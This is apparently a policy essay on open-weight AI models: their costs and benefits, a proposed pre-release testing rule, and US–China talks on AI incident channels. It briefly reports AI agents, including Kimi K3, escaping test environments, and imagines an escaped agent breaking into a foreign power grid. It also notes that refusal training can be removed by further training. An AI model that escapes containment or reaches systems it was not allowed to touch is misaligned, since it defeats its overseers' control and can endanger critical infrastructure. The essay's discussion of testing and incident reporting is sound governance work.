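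In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. When OpenAI's agents broke out, the company could stop them and change how it trained the next version, but anybody with enough computing power can run Kimi K3, including people who would not isolate it.

Many safeguards also disappear when a developer publishes a model. If Anthropic published the parameters that Fable and Mythos share, for example, everyone would have something close to Mythos, because Fable's stricter filters run on Anthropic's servers. A published model keeps any training it had to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can reverse this with some further training.

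Open models are no longer far behind closed models. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, a Chinese commentary on AI governance, reports that Kimi K3 came fourth of 189 models in an independent comparison, and that another Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, beat Mythos 5 on one test of finding software vulnerabilities. One test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking overall, but Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos will offer less protection as models with similar abilities become available to download.

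Kimi K3 is free to download but expensive to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so running it would require roughly eight high-end AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece. A server like that costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most people can't run the largest models on their own computers, but a university, a ministry or a criminal group could rent a server.

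Open models also have real benefits. Zhou says that leading Chinese open models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth. A national school service that used 10 billion tokens a month would pay $50,000 a month at $5 per million tokens, and $5,000 at a tenth of that price. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records abroad, and researchers can train it further on a language that large companies neglect.

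Outsiders can also study an open model without the developer's permission. They can train it further to look for hidden abilities, which the developer of a closed model may not allow. Open models are useful to defenders too. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face turned to in July, is open.

Many governments are drawn to downloadable AI models mainly because nobody can take them away once they have been downloaded. A clinic in Nairobi that depended on one of the models Anthropic had to withdraw in June would have lost it because of a decision in Washington, while a clinic with a downloaded model could have kept using it. This permanence is also the biggest danger, because if a model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can take it away from a criminal who has downloaded it.

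### A testing rule for models that nobody can recall

Under a common rule for open-weight models, evaluators would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Before release, they would need to try to remove the safeguards themselves, using a stated budget for further training, and then measure what the altered model can do. The budget should match what a likely attacker could afford. Refusals that disappear after a day of cheap training should not count as a safeguard.

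The rule would also need a safety margin, because people keep finding ways to improve the same model's performance. Suppose a model scores 35% on a hacking test with a threshold of 40%, and better tools add one percentage point a month. It reaches the threshold after five months. A developer that hosts the model can then strengthen its filters, but one that has published it cannot. To have a year's margin, a published model would have to score 28% or lower at release.

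Some developers argue that a new open model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available. This is often true, and banning the new model would then mostly hurt honest users. But the same argument can be made for every later release. If a regulator always allows a model that scores up to three points higher than the best open one, ten releases could raise the best open score by 30 points without breaking the rule. A regulator could prevent this by also setting a fixed limit for a few hazards, such as help with biological weapons.

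A developer near the threshold could host a model for several months before publishing it. Meanwhile, it could watch for misuse, share newly found flaws with software makers and still withdraw the model. The delay would matter little to users who could use the hosted version, but that version would not help a hospital that needs to keep its data on site. Developers can also leave the most dangerous biological material out of the training data. This is harder to undo than training the model to refuse requests, though someone who has the material could train the model on it later.

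Requiring a full frontier assessment every time someone adapts an open model would be unreasonable. A start-up that trains Kimi K3 to speak better Swahili has probably not made it better at hacking, and could not afford millions of dollars of tests. A cheap screening test would be enough in most cases, with a full assessment only if the score rose noticeably. Platforms such as Hugging Face could refuse to host versions that failed, but people could still share the files elsewhere, so the decision to release the original model still matters most.

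China's agreement matters more for rules on open-weight models than for any other part of a testing standard, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A rule without China would restrict companies such as Meta, which Zhou says released an open model in August, and leave the strongest ones untouched. China would lose some influence abroad if it held back its most capable models, but its own power stations and hospitals are exposed to any model it publishes. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and a Chinese model with the same abilities could too.

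### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about such dangers directly. Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Much of what they are supposed to have agreed exists only in remarks to reporters:

| Subject | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | White House fact sheet, September | An agenda, or any promise to act on the discussions |
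| A channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| AI should stay under human control | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting | Any specific duty |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, 20 November | What the guardrails are |
| Humans stay involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks, November | A written version |

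The September items appear in an American fact sheet, not in a text that both governments signed. The fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), said that the countries had "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the incident channel. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

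The Shenzhen agreements are even vaguer. jacquesthibs describes China's record of the meeting as short and lacking in detail. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included Bessent's point about military decisions. Without agreed wording, each side can later say it meant something narrower. For example, "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer turned the system on earlier that day.

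Even a modest channel for reporting incidents could prevent a serious mistake. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and gets into a Chinese electricity network. Chinese engineers would trace the intrusion to American servers and might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government. If Washington warned China within an hour and explained how to stop the agent, China would have much less reason to retaliate. China would still have to believe the explanation, which a real attacker might also offer. Technical details that helped stop the agent would make it more credible.

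The channel between Washington and Beijing, like a notification treaty modelled on the one after Chernobyl, works only if companies quickly report incidents to their own governments. The two governments should therefore agree in advance on a reporting deadline and a short list of incidents to report. The list could include any unauthorised access by an AI agent to a power, water, health or military system in the other country.

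### Access, cost and who writes the standards

Developing countries do not have a single position. Kenya and South Africa signed the September declaration, and Sierra Leone signed in Paris. India signed neither. According to the Center on International Cooperation, equitable access, control and accountability were among the main themes when countries raised AI in the General Assembly that September.

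Developing countries that want access to AI have a reason to support common rules if the rules come with expertise and test results. Kenya is better placed than most to benefit because it already belongs to the International Network that develops test methods. But a government that has just found an affordable model may suspect that it will lose the model under a new safety threshold, and that the companies asking for the threshold will sell it the replacement.

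According to World Bank figures quoted by Qing, a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the venture capital. Countries this far behind have more to lose from a general slowdown because they have received few of AI's benefits so far. They are also badly prepared for an attack on a hospital or a water system. A limit on only the most dangerous models would address this danger without delaying the benefits much.

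The United States has accepted part of this argument before. In July 2024, under the previous administration, it supported a Chinese resolution at the General Assembly that urged rich countries to close the AI gap (Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). China has since gained supporters on the issue. It leads a UN group on AI capacity-building with Zambia, and according to Fudan University, one of the group's events drew more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations.

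Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, rejected both over-regulation and under-regulation in his speech to the Council, according to The News International. He thought the Council should act before a disaster, because its responsibilities cover any technology that affects war and sovereignty. At the previous year's debate, India supported governance and standards that address risks and build trust, but also wanted them to promote innovation and make AI's benefits accessible to everyone (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). A common test method could meet those conditions more easily than a licensing system designed around a few American companies.

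Russia said the Council was the wrong place to write such rules. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western countries would use the Council to impose a self-interested approach, and that Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats to be heard, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). He preferred specialised forums that work by consensus and pointed to a report on autonomous weapons that government experts had adopted in Geneva that month.

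Repkin was right that Africa is underrepresented on the Security Council. It has 54 of the UN's 193 members (28%) but only three of the Council's fifteen seats (20%), none of them permanent. His fear of Western rules is less convincing, because Russia can veto any binding Council decision. A consensus rule would also let any country, including Russia, block a testing standard that nearly all African governments wanted.

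China wants the rules to be written through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began work in Shanghai this year. Fu calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and has invited other countries to join. Membership could give them a say that they lack in the American and British testing institutes. But a government that worries about American influence over standards has similar reasons to worry about an organisation that China proposed and hosts, especially if it promotes Chinese models. Before joining, governments would be sensible to ask who appoints the experts and whether they can publish a bad result about a Chinese company.

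Some governments may avoid choosing a side. Singapore signed the September declaration and, according to a Straits Times headline, is considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc. If both sides tested AI systems the same way, a country in that position could compare their test results and buy from either.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him calling AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start the talks.
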